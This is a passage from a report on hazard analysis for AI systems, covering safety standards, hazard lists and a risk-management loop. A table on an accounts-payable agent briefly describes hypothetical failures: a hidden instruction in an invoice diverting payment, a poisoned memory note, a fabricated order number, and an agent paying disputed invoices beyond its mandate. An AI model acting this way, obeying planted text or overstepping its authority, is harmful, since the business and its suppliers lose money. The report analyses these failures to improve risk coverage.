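# Hazard analysis and risk treatment for AI systems, from design to operation

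## What do hazard, risk and acceptable risk mean for an AI system?

Hazard analysis is the study of how a system could cause harm, and risk treatment is the work of reducing that danger to an acceptable level. Engineers developed both for machinery, vehicles and medical devices, and now apply them to AI systems. Most of these AI systems use machine learning, in which a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of the vocabulary borrowed from safety engineering fits AI awkwardly. For example, "hazard" has three meanings in the documents that AI developers work from.

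Most of the terms come from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on the exposure to the hazard, whether an event that can cause harm happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

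AI systems can also harm people without physically injuring them. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications, for example, interferes with their right to equal treatment. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), written to support the EU's AI Act, therefore covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Below, "harm" means injury, damage to health or property, or interference with fundamental rights.

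### A pedestrian in front of a car

Suppose a car uses a model to find pedestrians in images from its camera. The developers trained the model on street photographs, few of which showed children. The model fails to detect a child on a crossing, so the car does not brake and the child is hurt.

If a car's pedestrian detector is trained on too few photographs of children, that shortage is an AI hazard, meaning a root cause in the data, model, development process or use that stops an AI system from doing what its makers intend. A car that fails to brake is a hazard in the ordinary sense. A child in its path creates a hazardous situation, and the injury is the harm. The risk depends on more than the model. The car will rarely encounter a child on a fenced motorway but will encounter dozens every morning outside a school, and a driver who is watching the road may brake in time.

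The example resembles published test results. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports that eight pedestrian detectors had a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. It is less certain that the training data caused this gap, because children take up less of the image, and the pedestrians missed in the same tests tended to be small in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a later evaluation of eight detectors, examined whether gaps between groups persist among pedestrians of similar size in the image.

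*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) uses pedestrian detection to illustrate the causes of bias. Bias can enter when developers collect or prepare the data. It can also come from design decisions, such as the choice of loss function (the measure of error minimised in training) or the metric used to judge the result. The paper gives skin colour as an example, citing an earlier study in which standard detectors did markedly better on light-skinned pedestrians. Newer tests in *Bias Behind the Wheel* found an average difference by skin tone of only 0.44%, but three of the four general-purpose detectors showed significant gaps of 2.17% to 3.9%, and the average gap grew from 0.15% by day to 3.16% at night. To find out which AI hazard it has, a team will need to test its own detector in the lighting conditions in which the car will drive.

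### Three meanings of "hazard"

"Potential source of harm" could describe almost anything in the example, from the photographs to the car. The car industry's standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is narrower. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction, as when a camera stops working. But nothing in the example malfunctioned. The camera worked, the software ran as its developers built it, and the model gave the answer its training had led it to give.

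ISO covered that case in a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning an incomplete specification or a technical capability too weak for the conditions, and its introduction names machine learning as an area where they matter. ISO changed the definition of hazard to match, from a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour of the system under analysis, as in ISO 26262, to one caused by *hazardous* behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle.

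In ISO 21448, the insufficiency is an indirect cause of the hazard, not the hazard itself. A triggering condition, such as dusk, activates the detector's insufficiency, and the detector misses a pedestrian. If no other part of the system compensates, the car drives on at speed, and that behaviour creates the hazard. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

Schnitzer and colleagues look for hazards much earlier, during development. They define AI hazards as "the underlying causes for the inability to uphold the intended functionality". The intended functionality depends on the application and can include fairness. For example, a CV-screening tool that discriminates by gender doesn't function as intended, even if it is accurate overall. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI safety concern" for the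 same kind of root cause when it affects safety.

From here on, "hazard" by itself has the Guide 51 meaning and "AI hazard" means the root cause. (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that comes up later, has a definition of its own.) Applied to the example, the terms line up like this:

| What happens | Term from here on | Nearest term in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The training photographs contain few children | AI hazard | A possible cause of a performance insufficiency |
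| The detector misses a child at dusk | Effect of the AI hazard | Output insufficiency |
| The car does not brake | Hazard | Hazardous behaviour, which causes the hazard |
| The child is in the car's path | Hazardous situation | Hazardous event |
| The car injures the child | Harm | Harm |

Listing hazards and AI hazards together leads to double counting. Suppose a team estimates that its car will injure one pedestrian in every hundred million kilometres by failing to brake, and enters this in its list of hazards. A colleague then adds "too few children in the training data" as a second hazard, with its own estimate of injuries. The first figure already includes those injuries, so the total is too high. If the team later retrains the model on better photographs and crosses off the second entry, it will seem to have removed a whole hazard, but the car can still fail to brake for other reasons,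 such as a dirty lens. One AI hazard can contribute to several hazards, and a hazard usually has several AI hazards among its causes. Keeping two separate lists, with links between them, avoids the double counting.

Medical device makers have the same problem. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide for them from the consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of wrong information on a display. The display cannot directly harm anyone because it is one link in a chain of causes, so many companies use "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation.

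### Data, the life cycle and the order of work

Developers usually divide their labelled examples (here, photographs in which someone has marked every pedestrian) into three sets. The model learns from the training set. During development, they use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to catch overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They use the test set only for the final evaluation. Schnitzer and colleagues list misuse of the test set as a separate AI hazard, because the system's quality assurance relies on the test results, and a model that has trained on the test images will score well on them even if it does poorly on others. Even when the test set is kept separate, a model can miss many children and still get an excellent overall score if all three sets come from photographs that show few children.

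AI hazards can enter at any point in a system's life. Schnitzer and colleagues divide that life into five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides what the detector is for and describes its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work: which roads, what weather, what light.
2. **Data collection and preparation.** The team gathers and labels photographs. The shortage of children enters here.
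3. **Modelling.** The team chooses a type of model and a loss function, and trains the model.
4. **Evaluation and deployment.** The team runs the detector on the test set and then puts it on the road, where the traffic may turn out to be unlike the test images.
5. **Monitoring and maintenance.** Streets change after the launch. When the incoming images drift away from the ones the model learned from, its performance can fall without anyone having touched it.

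Other models divide the life cycle differently. Some separate evaluation from deployment, which Schnitzer and colleagues merged because developers evaluate throughout. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines the life cycle as running from conception to retirement and includes decommissioning, which is not a separate stage in the five-stage version.

*Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a guideline for organisations of any kind, gives the order of work. A team identifies risks, then estimates, evaluates and treats them. For the detector, identifying means noticing that the car might not brake for a child and tracing the possible causes. Estimating means working out how often that would happen and how bad the injuries would be. Evaluating means comparing the estimate with a limit. If the risk is over the limit, the team treats it, perhaps with more photographs of children or a lower speed near schools,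 and then estimates again, since a treatment can fall short or create a new problem. The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk.

ISO 31000 calls the second step "analysis", while Schnitzer and colleagues, who base their process for managing AI hazards on the standard, call it "estimation". The standard's sequence of steps carries over to AI safety well enough, but its definition of risk does not. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a good or bad effect that an organisation faces. A company could meet all its objectives while its cars injured other people. CEN-CENELEC's draft excludes risks faced by organisations and considers only the probability and severity of harm.

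### Acceptable risk

According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, no product is free of risk. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. It also advises against using the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because the public tends to understand it as a promise of protection from every hazard. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" on a label.

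Under this definition, whether a risk is acceptable is a judgement that depends on the context and the time. ISO/IEC expect the acceptable level to need review as technology improves, since a risk that was too expensive to reduce ten years ago may be cheap to reduce today. Neither Guide 51 nor the European draft gives a numerical limit. CEN-CENELEC require the provider of an AI system to set objective criteria for acceptability, so much depends on how the provider chooses them. This report discusses that choice later.

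### The semantic gap

All of this assumes that engineers can say what the system should do. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 assumes engineers specify each component completely, refine the specification step by step, and verify each step against the one before. This is difficult for a pedestrian detector because "pedestrian" is hard to define. The word presumably includes a person in a wheelchair and someone half hidden behind a sofa they are carrying. Rules capture such a category only partly, so people rely on examples. But a training set of examples is no substitute for a specification, because it covers only the cases in it, while a specification covers every case that fits its terms, possibly an infinite number.

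*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting problem the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification covers. The paper traces the gap to three causes. First, the surroundings are complicated and keep changing, as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt to automated cars. Second, the system itself is complicated and hard to predict. Third, the machine takes over decisions from a human, so someone must specify judgements that drivers used to make without writing them down.

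Burton and colleagues argue that this difficulty remains with machine learning, in a different form. Developers can train a detector without defining a pedestrian, but somebody then has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their illustration, a model gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The model's workings are hard to decipher, and training, rather than the developers, set the numbers inside it that produce its answers. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) add that testing cannot simply make up for this, because how finely to describe the operating conditions is still a research question, and a cautious description requires an impractically large number of test samples.

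Conventional engineering has a version of this problem too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) compares writing requirements for a learned component with writing them for avionics or infusion pumps, and attributes the difference to how much perception and judgement has passed from an accountable human to the machine. It also gives an example of narrowing the gap, in which "identify a pedestrian" becomes a requirement that no rectangle the detector draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole pedestrian. Anyone can check this requirement, but missing a child doesn't violate it, because the detector then draws no rectangle. A second requirement is needed for missed pedestrians, and someone has to choose which pedestrians to include in the tests.

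Carmakers can also limit the conditions that the specification has to cover. Burton and colleagues describe automated driving restricted to certain stretches of highway in good weather, or to mapped districts of a city, though the car can then do less. Alternatively, developers can add a function for each new case, such as microphones that recognise a siren and the direction it comes from. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), this is how they usually close the gaps they find. Each addition makes the vehicle more complex, and new rare cases keep arising on open roads.

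## How are lists of AI hazards built, and how complete are they?

No list can cover every street scene that an automated car will encounter. The mistakes that lead to a poor pedestrian detector are easier to list, because similar ones occur in other machine-learning projects. For example, developers mislabel data, tune a model on images meant for the final test, or stop checking the model after launch. A team that starts from a list of such mistakes doesn't have to discover each one itself.

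When safety engineers do a preliminary hazard analysis early in a design, they start from a list of the significant hazards that such a design may have. Annex I of the EU's Machinery Directive contains such a list for a whole sector, and Schnitzer and colleagues followed its example when they compiled a list of 24 AI hazards in 2023. These AI hazards tend to cause harm less directly than a machine's hazards do. A moving blade can injure someone by itself, whereas poor development documentation hurts people only after several other things have gone wrong.

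### Search, extraction and merging

To compile a list from the literature, researchers search for sources, extract the hazards from each one, merge duplicates and classify the hazards that remain. They can miss or lose hazards at every step.

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to gather existing taxonomies (classification schemes) of AI risk into one database. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven collections of preprints for English-language documents whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI, some kind of framework or review, and a word for risk. Two of the researchers marked a random sample of the results as relevant or irrelevant. A program then used those marks to sort the documents, putting those most likely to be relevant first.

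The researchers checked the search against four key papers that it should have found. Three came up. The program had ranked the fourth several thousand papers further down, which the researchers attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They noticed the problem because they already knew the paper. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which helps find papers that nobody on the team knows.

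Their exclusion rules removed documents about a single sector, a single category of risk, or the sources of risk in general terms. Those rules suit a broad overview of the field, but they exclude some of the documents that would be most useful to the makers of a pedestrian detector. For example, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) examines five weaknesses of the models that automated cars use to perceive the road: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. It notes that risk analyses have given less attention to plausibility (roughly, whether an output makes sense in its surroundings). The list of 24 AI hazards has no entry for plausibility.

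Merging needs more judgement. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) describe how they merged risk sources for a list derived from the EU AI Act instead of the literature. They split the Act's requirements for high-risk systems at modal verbs such as "shall", which gave 111 candidates, and discarded 24 that put no duty of their own on a provider or user of AI. Four raters read the remaining 87 and, wherever a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, named the risk's source in their own words. For the rule that data sets must be representative, free of errors and complete, one rater wrote "Incomplete data".

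Two researchers then separately merged labels with the same meaning, without knowing who had written each one. They kept only labels they could trace to the legal text, and discussed their differences until they agreed. Only a minority of the 87 requirements address an AI-specific risk source. Most call for a process or a document, so a provider can't simply use the Act's articles as its hazard list.

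Even carefully merged lists of hazards contain overlapping entries. Schnitzer and colleagues' 2023 list has separate entries for "discriminative data bias" and "insufficient data representation", but a shortage of children in a system's training photographs fits both.

### The 24 AI hazards

Schnitzer and colleagues' list draws on work about several sectors, such as driving and health care, and several disciplines, including safety, ethics and security. Most entries cite two sources, and none cites more than four. The stage numbers in the table refer to the life cycle described earlier: scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), modelling (3), evaluation and deployment (4), and monitoring and maintenance (5).

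| No. | AI hazard | What goes wrong | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | The description of the conditions of use is too poor to test against | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 2 | Inappropriate degree of automation | The system acts with too little human involvement | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 3 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | The metrics do not reflect what the system is for | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System |
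| 4 | Insufficient development documentation | Nobody can reconstruct the developers' decisions | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 5 | Inappropriate transparency to end users | Users misunderstand the system and misuse it | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 6 | Missing hardware requirements | The hardware lacks computing power | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 7 | Untrustworthy data source | Poor data come in from outside | 2 | Procedural | System |
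| 8 | Lack of data understanding | Developers misread their own data | 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 9 | Discriminative data bias | The data put a group of people at a disadvantage | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| 10 | Harm to data privacy | The data contain personal information | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| 11 | Incorrect data labels | The model learns from wrong answers | 2 | Technical | System |
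| 12 | Data poisoning | An attacker plants malicious training data | 2 | Technical | System |
| 13 | Insufficient data representation | The training data do not match real use, or lack rare cases | 2 | Technical | System |
| 14 | Problems of synthetic data | Simulated data differ from real data | 2 | Technical | System |
| 15 | Inappropriate data splitting | Developers train on the test data | 2 | Procedural | System |
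| 16 | Poor model design choices | Developers pick an unsuitable model | 1, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 17 | Over- and underfitting | The model fits its training data too closely or too loosely | 3 | Technical | System |
| 18 | Lack of explainability | Developers cannot see why the model errs | 3 | Socio-technical | System |
| 19 | Unreliability in corner cases | The model fails on rare or ambiguous inputs | 3 | Technical | System |
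| 20 | Lack of robustness | A small change in the input changes the output a lot | 3 | Technical | System |
| 21 | Uncertainty concerns | The model gives no confidence level, or a wrong one | 3 | Technical | System |
| 22 | Operational data issues | Real inputs differ from the test set | 4 | Technical | Application |
| 23 | Data drift | The inputs change over time | 5 | Technical | System |
| 24 | Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and outputs changes | 5 | Technical | System |

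The last three columns are the axes of the classification. The stage shows when to act. The mode determines how to act. Technical AI hazards have metrics and remedies, socio-technical hazards also call for social and cultural judgement, and procedural hazards come from people's decisions and are hard to quantify. The level determines who acts. Developers are mainly responsible for the AI system, which is the software. The application also includes the hardware and the surroundings, so experts in the field of use have to take part.

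Overfitting in a pedestrian detector is simple to classify. Its stage is modelling because it arises while the model is learning. It is technical because developers can measure it by comparing scores on the training and validation sets, and can reduce it with standard techniques. It belongs at system level because both the problem and the remedy lie in the software.

Bias in a recruitment tool is harder to classify. If the tool learned from past applications that disadvantage women, the bias entered at stage 2, with the data. Developers can compare the tool's results for men and women, but the hazard is socio-technical because discrimination has no single technical definition and someone has to decide which differences are unfair. Schnitzer and colleagues put it at system level because it is a fault in the data, though developers shouldn't have to decide alone what counts as fair.

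Suppose a hiring tool could either reject applicants by itself or only rank them for a recruiter. The team chooses between these during scoping and has to revisit the choice at deployment and in operation, so the hazard "inappropriate degree of automation" belongs to stages 1, 4 and 5. The hazard is procedural because no metric will settle the choice, and the team handles it by writing down its reasons. It is also an application-level hazard because those reasons depend on the recruiters and applicants as well as the software.

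Some of the codes are debatable. Schnitzer and colleagues code "inappropriate data splitting" as procedural, but a program can search for images that appear in both the training and test sets. They don't report whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. For the later work on the AI Act, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues had their four raters practise on 21 requirements, and revised the instructions until agreement reached 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

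A bigger limit is that Schnitzer and colleagues consolidated this first version of the list around the requirements of one industrial case, a fault detector for power grids, although they wanted hazards that could occur in any AI application. The list mainly covers deep neural networks, models that pass their input through many layers of simple calculations. They describe it as preliminary and planned to extend it. Each project is supposed to filter out the entries that don't apply to it.

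### Lists of causes and lists of harms

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database built by Slattery and colleagues, is far longer. At its launch in August 2024, *The AI Risk Repository* contained 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. Three updates have added 31 more sources, and the published version of *The AI risk repository* (2026) has 1,725 risks from 74 sources. These totals count entries rather than distinct risks, so two documents that describe the same danger produce two entries. The compilers record each risk as its source presents it to avoid imposing an interpretation.

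Each entry has two classifications. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy sorts the risks into 24 subdomains within seven areas: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

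In the April 2025 version of the repository, Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks occur after deployment and 13% before it. By contrast, all but three of the 24 AI hazards can arise during scoping, data preparation or modelling. Much of the difference arises because the two lists cover different points in the chain from cause to harm. The makers of a recruitment tool can find "discriminative data bias", one of the 24 hazards, while gathering old applications. "Unfair discrimination", one of the repository's subdomains, happens when the finished tool turns women away. Developers need to know what to fix, while the repository's readers, who include policymakers and auditors, also need to know what could happen to people.

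The percentages depend on which documents are in the database. MIT Sloan reported that at the launch, authors attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. By April 2025, with 22 more sources, the figures were 41% and 39%. They measure what people write about, so they don't show how often AI or humans cause harm.

Any single list leaves out many of the risks in the repository. The median source covers 8 of its 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 19. When the repository launched, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, said that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. A 2024 entry under Schnitzer's name, probably the published version of the 24-hazard list, covers six subdomains.

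A low score isn't necessarily a fault. The developers of a grid fault detector, for example, have little use for an entry on the cultural devaluation of human work. The scoring categories also come from the literature being scored. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks and added categories when they found risks that didn't fit, so a danger that nobody had written about would not lower any list's score.

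Auditors need a different kind of list. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, built its list from work on more than fifty of them in twelve sectors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes version 3.0.0, which has 70 subcategories in ten categories. Five categories concern how a system treats people and how well it works: fairness, privacy, reliability, transparency, and security together with misuse. Two concern the organisation behind the system, one covering its governance and the other whether it has the skills and leadership to use AI. Another covers environmental damage, and another covers AI agents, which plan and act with little human involvement. The tenth covers people's relationship with AI, including relying on it too much.

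Eticas sets the number of subcategories by splitting any risk that needs two different test methods and merging risks that auditors would always test together. A thorough audit usually covers between ten and thirty subcategories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider the MIT repository too long for planning an audit. They also object that it lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side, though the first is a way for a risk to surface, the second is a harm and the third is a root cause. They accept that this mixing comes from preserving what the sources wrote.

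The Eticas taxonomy separates harms from their causes. For example, the subcategory for unequal outcomes names the harm, worse results for a protected group, and lists the forms it can take, such as barriers for disabled people or poorer service for some groups. Unrepresentative training data is a possible cause, which the auditor considers when recommending a remedy. This separation makes tests clearer. Outsiders can only partly judge how complete the taxonomy is, because Eticas has published 32 of the 70 subcategories and treats the other 38 as still in development.

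Annex A of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management has a table that links hazards to risk scenarios, hazardous situations and the harms that may follow, according to the contents of the German edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). This format makes it harder to count a cause and its effect as two separate risks.

The annex is only about five pages long and is "informative", meaning it offers examples but sets no requirements. The draft's binding clauses on identifying risk begin with the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and risk-related characteristics, and only then turn to hazards. The wording may still change, because the German public consultation on the CEN-CENELEC draft did not close until 11 November 2026.

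### Testing the list on an agent

It is hard to tell what a hazard list lacks from its entries alone, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared theirs with the twelve risk areas that NIST, the US standards agency, published for generative AI. Their list covered seven areas directly and four partially, but it did not cover intellectual property. They reported this gap instead of forcing a match so that users would know to look elsewhere for that risk.

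The 24 AI hazards can be checked in a similar way against a kind of system they were not designed for. One example is an agent in a company's accounts department that uses a large language model and software tools to read invoices, look up orders, pay suppliers and answer their emails. Several of the hazards apply. Letting the agent pay suppliers without approval may be an inappropriate degree of automation, and its inputs will drift as suppliers change their invoices. The company cannot check for other hazards, such as wrong labels or a badly split test set, if it bought the model and cannot inspect the training data.

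Some of the most obvious ways for the agent to fail have no proper place on the list:

| What goes wrong | Nearest AI hazard | What that entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents an order number to match an invoice | 21, uncertainty concerns | Fabrication itself; the entry is about confidence levels |
| A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent pays into a different account | 12, data poisoning | Hostile text that arrives during use, after training |
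| The agent takes "clear the backlog" as permission to pay disputed invoices | 2, inappropriate degree of automation | How the agent interprets instructions, and which tools it can use |
| The agent sends one supplier's bank details to another | 10, harm to data privacy | Information that the agent reads while working |
| A false note in the agent's stored memory misdirects later payments | 12, data poisoning | Memory that builds up during use |
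| The agent and a supplier's agent repeat and enlarge each other's errors | None | Interaction between agents |

One could stretch the existing entries to cover most of these, but the usual tests for those entries might miss them. For example, "lack of robustness" might include the hidden instruction, since both involve an input that makes the model behave wrongly. But robustness is usually tested by making small changes to the input, such as adding noise to a measurement, and seeing whether the output changes. A hidden instruction can be an ordinary, well-formed sentence, so an agent could pass this test and still follow the instruction, and the team would have recorded the hazard as checked.

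Newer lists cover agents better. Eticas has a category for them, with one group of risks for actions and tools and another for multi-agent systems. The category started as an internal draft with seven subcategories, and Eticas published it after trying it out. The nine sources in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) include work on fabricated answers, attacks on language models and failures among several agents. Before that update, only 5% of the repository's sources mentioned risks from multiple agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues estimate that agents came into use within about eighteen months, while standards and laws take years to negotiate, so official lists are likely to lag behind new kinds of system.

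Another way to find gaps is to start from past incidents, as two of the sources in the same update did. Li and colleagues built a taxonomy from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie used 135 incidents with chatbots. Incident records can reveal failures that experts overlooked, but they include only failures that have already happened and become known, so a list that covers every recorded incident could still be incomplete.

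### Do checklists narrow attention?

A team may stop looking for hazards once it has worked through a list of 24. The makers of the accounts agent could go carefully through the whole list and never ask what happens if an invoice contains instructions. A longer list might not help, because few teams will read 1,725 entries carefully. Even researchers who classify risks can be influenced by the list they start with. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework gave them a particular "lens" on everything they sorted afterwards, which they tried to counter by keeping to the sources' original wording.

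A team without a list relies on its memory, which also has gaps. Data scientists who have never worked on a system that changes after launch may not think of drift, and using a list takes them little time. A list can also show what is missing. Eticas leaves a visibly empty slot in its records when it has identified a way for a risk to surface but has no test for it yet.

Neither Schnitzer and colleagues nor Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared teams that used their list with teams that worked without one, so it is unclear how much a list helps or how much it narrows a team's attention. It probably helps for a team to write down how its system could fail before it opens the list, because the list can then add to those ideas without shaping them. Afterwards, the team can use methods that derive hazards from the system's design to look for any that its ideas and the list missed.

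## How does hazard management run alongside development?

A hazard list is most useful while a team can still change the system, so Schnitzer and colleagues designed a process called AI Hazard Management to go with their list of 24 AI hazards. A team checks for hazards while it develops the system and repeats the check at each of the five life-cycle stages. The process follows ISO 31000 but merges estimating and evaluating a risk into one step, because the two overlap heavily in AI development.

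### The loop

At each stage, the team goes through the same steps:

1. It selects the AI hazards that can arise at that stage.
2. It removes those that don't matter for this project and writes down why.
3. For each remaining hazard, it chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion, the condition that decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. It measures the system against the criterion.
5. If the system fails, the team treats the hazard.
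6. It measures again, and returns to step 5 if the system still fails.

The team documents each step as it goes.

The first filter requires no judgement, because the list gives the stage numbers for every hazard. Seven of the 24 hazards can arise during scoping, eleven during data collection and preparation, nine during modelling, six during evaluation and deployment, and seven during monitoring and maintenance. Eight hazards can arise in more than one stage, so a team that removed no hazards from the list would make 40 checks over the life cycle.

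The second filter takes judgement, because a hazard that is central to a recruitment tool may be irrelevant to a program that predicts when a machine will need repair. Data scientists and experts in the field of use decide together which hazards to keep, and they have to justify each inclusion and exclusion. Their written reasons let others challenge an exclusion later, for example when the system starts to receive a new kind of data.

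The team assesses a hazard according to its mode. For a procedural hazard, the developer writes down the reasons for each decision, and a second person checks whether they are correct and make sense. For technical and socio-technical hazards, the team sets thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues want business representatives to help set them, because the right threshold depends on the consequences of an error. A medical system that overlooks an illness may do more damage than a recruitment tool that overlooks a good applicant, so an error rate that is acceptable for the recruitment tool could be too high for the medical system.

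Treating one hazard can make another worse. For example, developers commonly treat a lack of robustness with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples and retraining the model. If that is too complicated or expensive, they can use regularisation, which changes the loss function. But regularisation may lower the model's overall performance, and the model may then fail a criterion it had passed. The team therefore has to consider such trade-offs before choosing a treatment and test for them afterwards.

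The loop ends when the system meets every criterion or when the team concludes it can't. In the second case, the process requires a warning to the developer and additional safeguards. It doesn't specify the safeguards or who decides whether the project goes ahead. A team might limit where the system operates, have a person confirm each decision, or abandon the project.

### Why the timing matters

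Schnitzer and colleagues consider it crucial to find AI hazards as early as possible. They give no cost figures, but early treatment should usually be cheaper because each stage builds on the one before. Suppose the developers of a fault detector for power grids have recordings from only one region. If they notice this during data collection, they can ask for more recordings. After the final evaluation, they would also have to retrain the model and repeat the tests. Some early mistakes are even harder to correct. A team that plans its performance requirements badly during scoping may discover much later that its system cannot meet them.

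An analysis written after the model is finished is also less trustworthy. A team that already knows the results can choose a criterion the model will pass. For example, if performance falls by twelve percentage points on noisy data, the team may set the limit at fifteen. People also forget why they made earlier decisions, so a developer who has to explain a year later why the team ignored a hazard may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. And if the launch date is already fixed, the team has an incentive to report only the hazards it can treat quickly.

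### A fault detector for power grids

One example of the process is a system that detects high-impedance ground faults. In such a fault, current leaks from a power line to the ground through something that conducts poorly, such as a tree or dry soil. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. The system uses a deep neural network to decide whether recordings of voltage and current show a fault. If it detects one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do. Schnitzer and colleagues use this system to follow four AI hazards through the process.

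The second filter removes **discriminative data bias**. The developers used only voltage and current measurements, which contain no information about people, so the paper concludes that this hazard can have no effect. The team records that argument and takes no further action on the hazard.

This exclusion does not cover unrepresentative recordings. If most of the recordings came from cities, the detector might miss more faults in the countryside, where people would then face a greater danger of fire. In the list of 24, that problem comes under "insufficient data representation", which is not one of the four examples. The team can safely exclude the first hazard only if it also checks this one.

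**Lack of robustness** stays on the list, but only for ordinary noise in the measurements. The paper sets aside deliberate attacks because an attacker would need extreme effort to create false measurements and get them into the system. (The team would need to revisit that reason if attacks became easier.) Noise is a more realistic problem. To test its effect, data scientists and grid experts create a second data set with realistic disturbances, mainly by simulation, and compare the detector's performance on the two sets. The acceptance criterion is the largest drop in performance they will tolerate. If the drop is larger, they can retrain the model on disturbed examples and measure again. They also have to check overall performance, because greater robustness can reduce accuracy.

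The paper gives no figures for this test, but invented ones show why the last check matters. Suppose the detector finds 90% of faults in the original recordings and 80% in the noisy ones, and the team allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the two. After retraining, it finds 84% and 81%. The gap is now three points, so the detector passes, but it has gained one point on the noisy recordings and lost six on the original ones. A separate minimum for overall performance could catch that loss.

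**Inappropriate transparency to end users** matters because nobody can easily follow how a deep neural network reaches its answer, and acting on that answer can have consequences as severe as shutting down the grid. Transparency is hard to measure, so the team asks what the users, who are experts themselves, need to know. The treatment is a dashboard that reports each suspected fault and shows the measurements that led to the alert.

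This may not help much. Even specialists struggle to identify these faults, so an operator looking at the measurements may not be able to tell whether the alert is correct. And if the detector misses a fault, the operator gets no alert to check. The paper also sets no criterion for a good enough dashboard. One option would be to show operators a mixture of true and false alerts and count how many they judge correctly.

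**Data drift** is relevant because grids differ in size and location, and temperature and humidity affect the measurements. A detector trained in one place may do worse in another, and climate change may alter the inputs even if the detector never moves. Developers can retrain the detector with data from a new grid before installing it there. Once it is in use, they can regularly compare recent measurements with the training data and retrain the detector if the two differ significantly. The paper leaves the team to decide how often to compare them and how large a difference is significant.

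This example also shows a weakness in the first filter. The list assigns data drift only to monitoring and maintenance, so a team that followed the stage numbers strictly would not consider it until the detector was in use. Yet the paper recommends preparing during development for foreseeable changes. A team should therefore consider the hazards of later stages when it plans its data collection.

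All four assessments depend on the current design, in which a person makes the final decision. If a later version cut off the power by itself, people could no longer use the dashboard to stop a mistake in time, and the team would have to repeat the loop.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process instead of running it during the detector's development. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They report no test results or measured reduction in risk. For robustness, they assume that the detector fails its test and then describe what the team could do about it. Their conclusion that the example "showed the framework's effectiveness" is therefore too strong.

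The interviews suggest that people who know a real project can answer the questions in the process. But the interviews can't show that the process makes a system safer than ordinary good practice would, because there was no comparison. The developers might have tested for noise and drift anyway. The effort required is also unclear, since the four hours of interviews don't include the time needed to simulate disturbances, retrain a model or build a dashboard. A stronger study would introduce the process at the start of some projects but not others, and then compare the problems that emerge after launch.

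### The loop in European law

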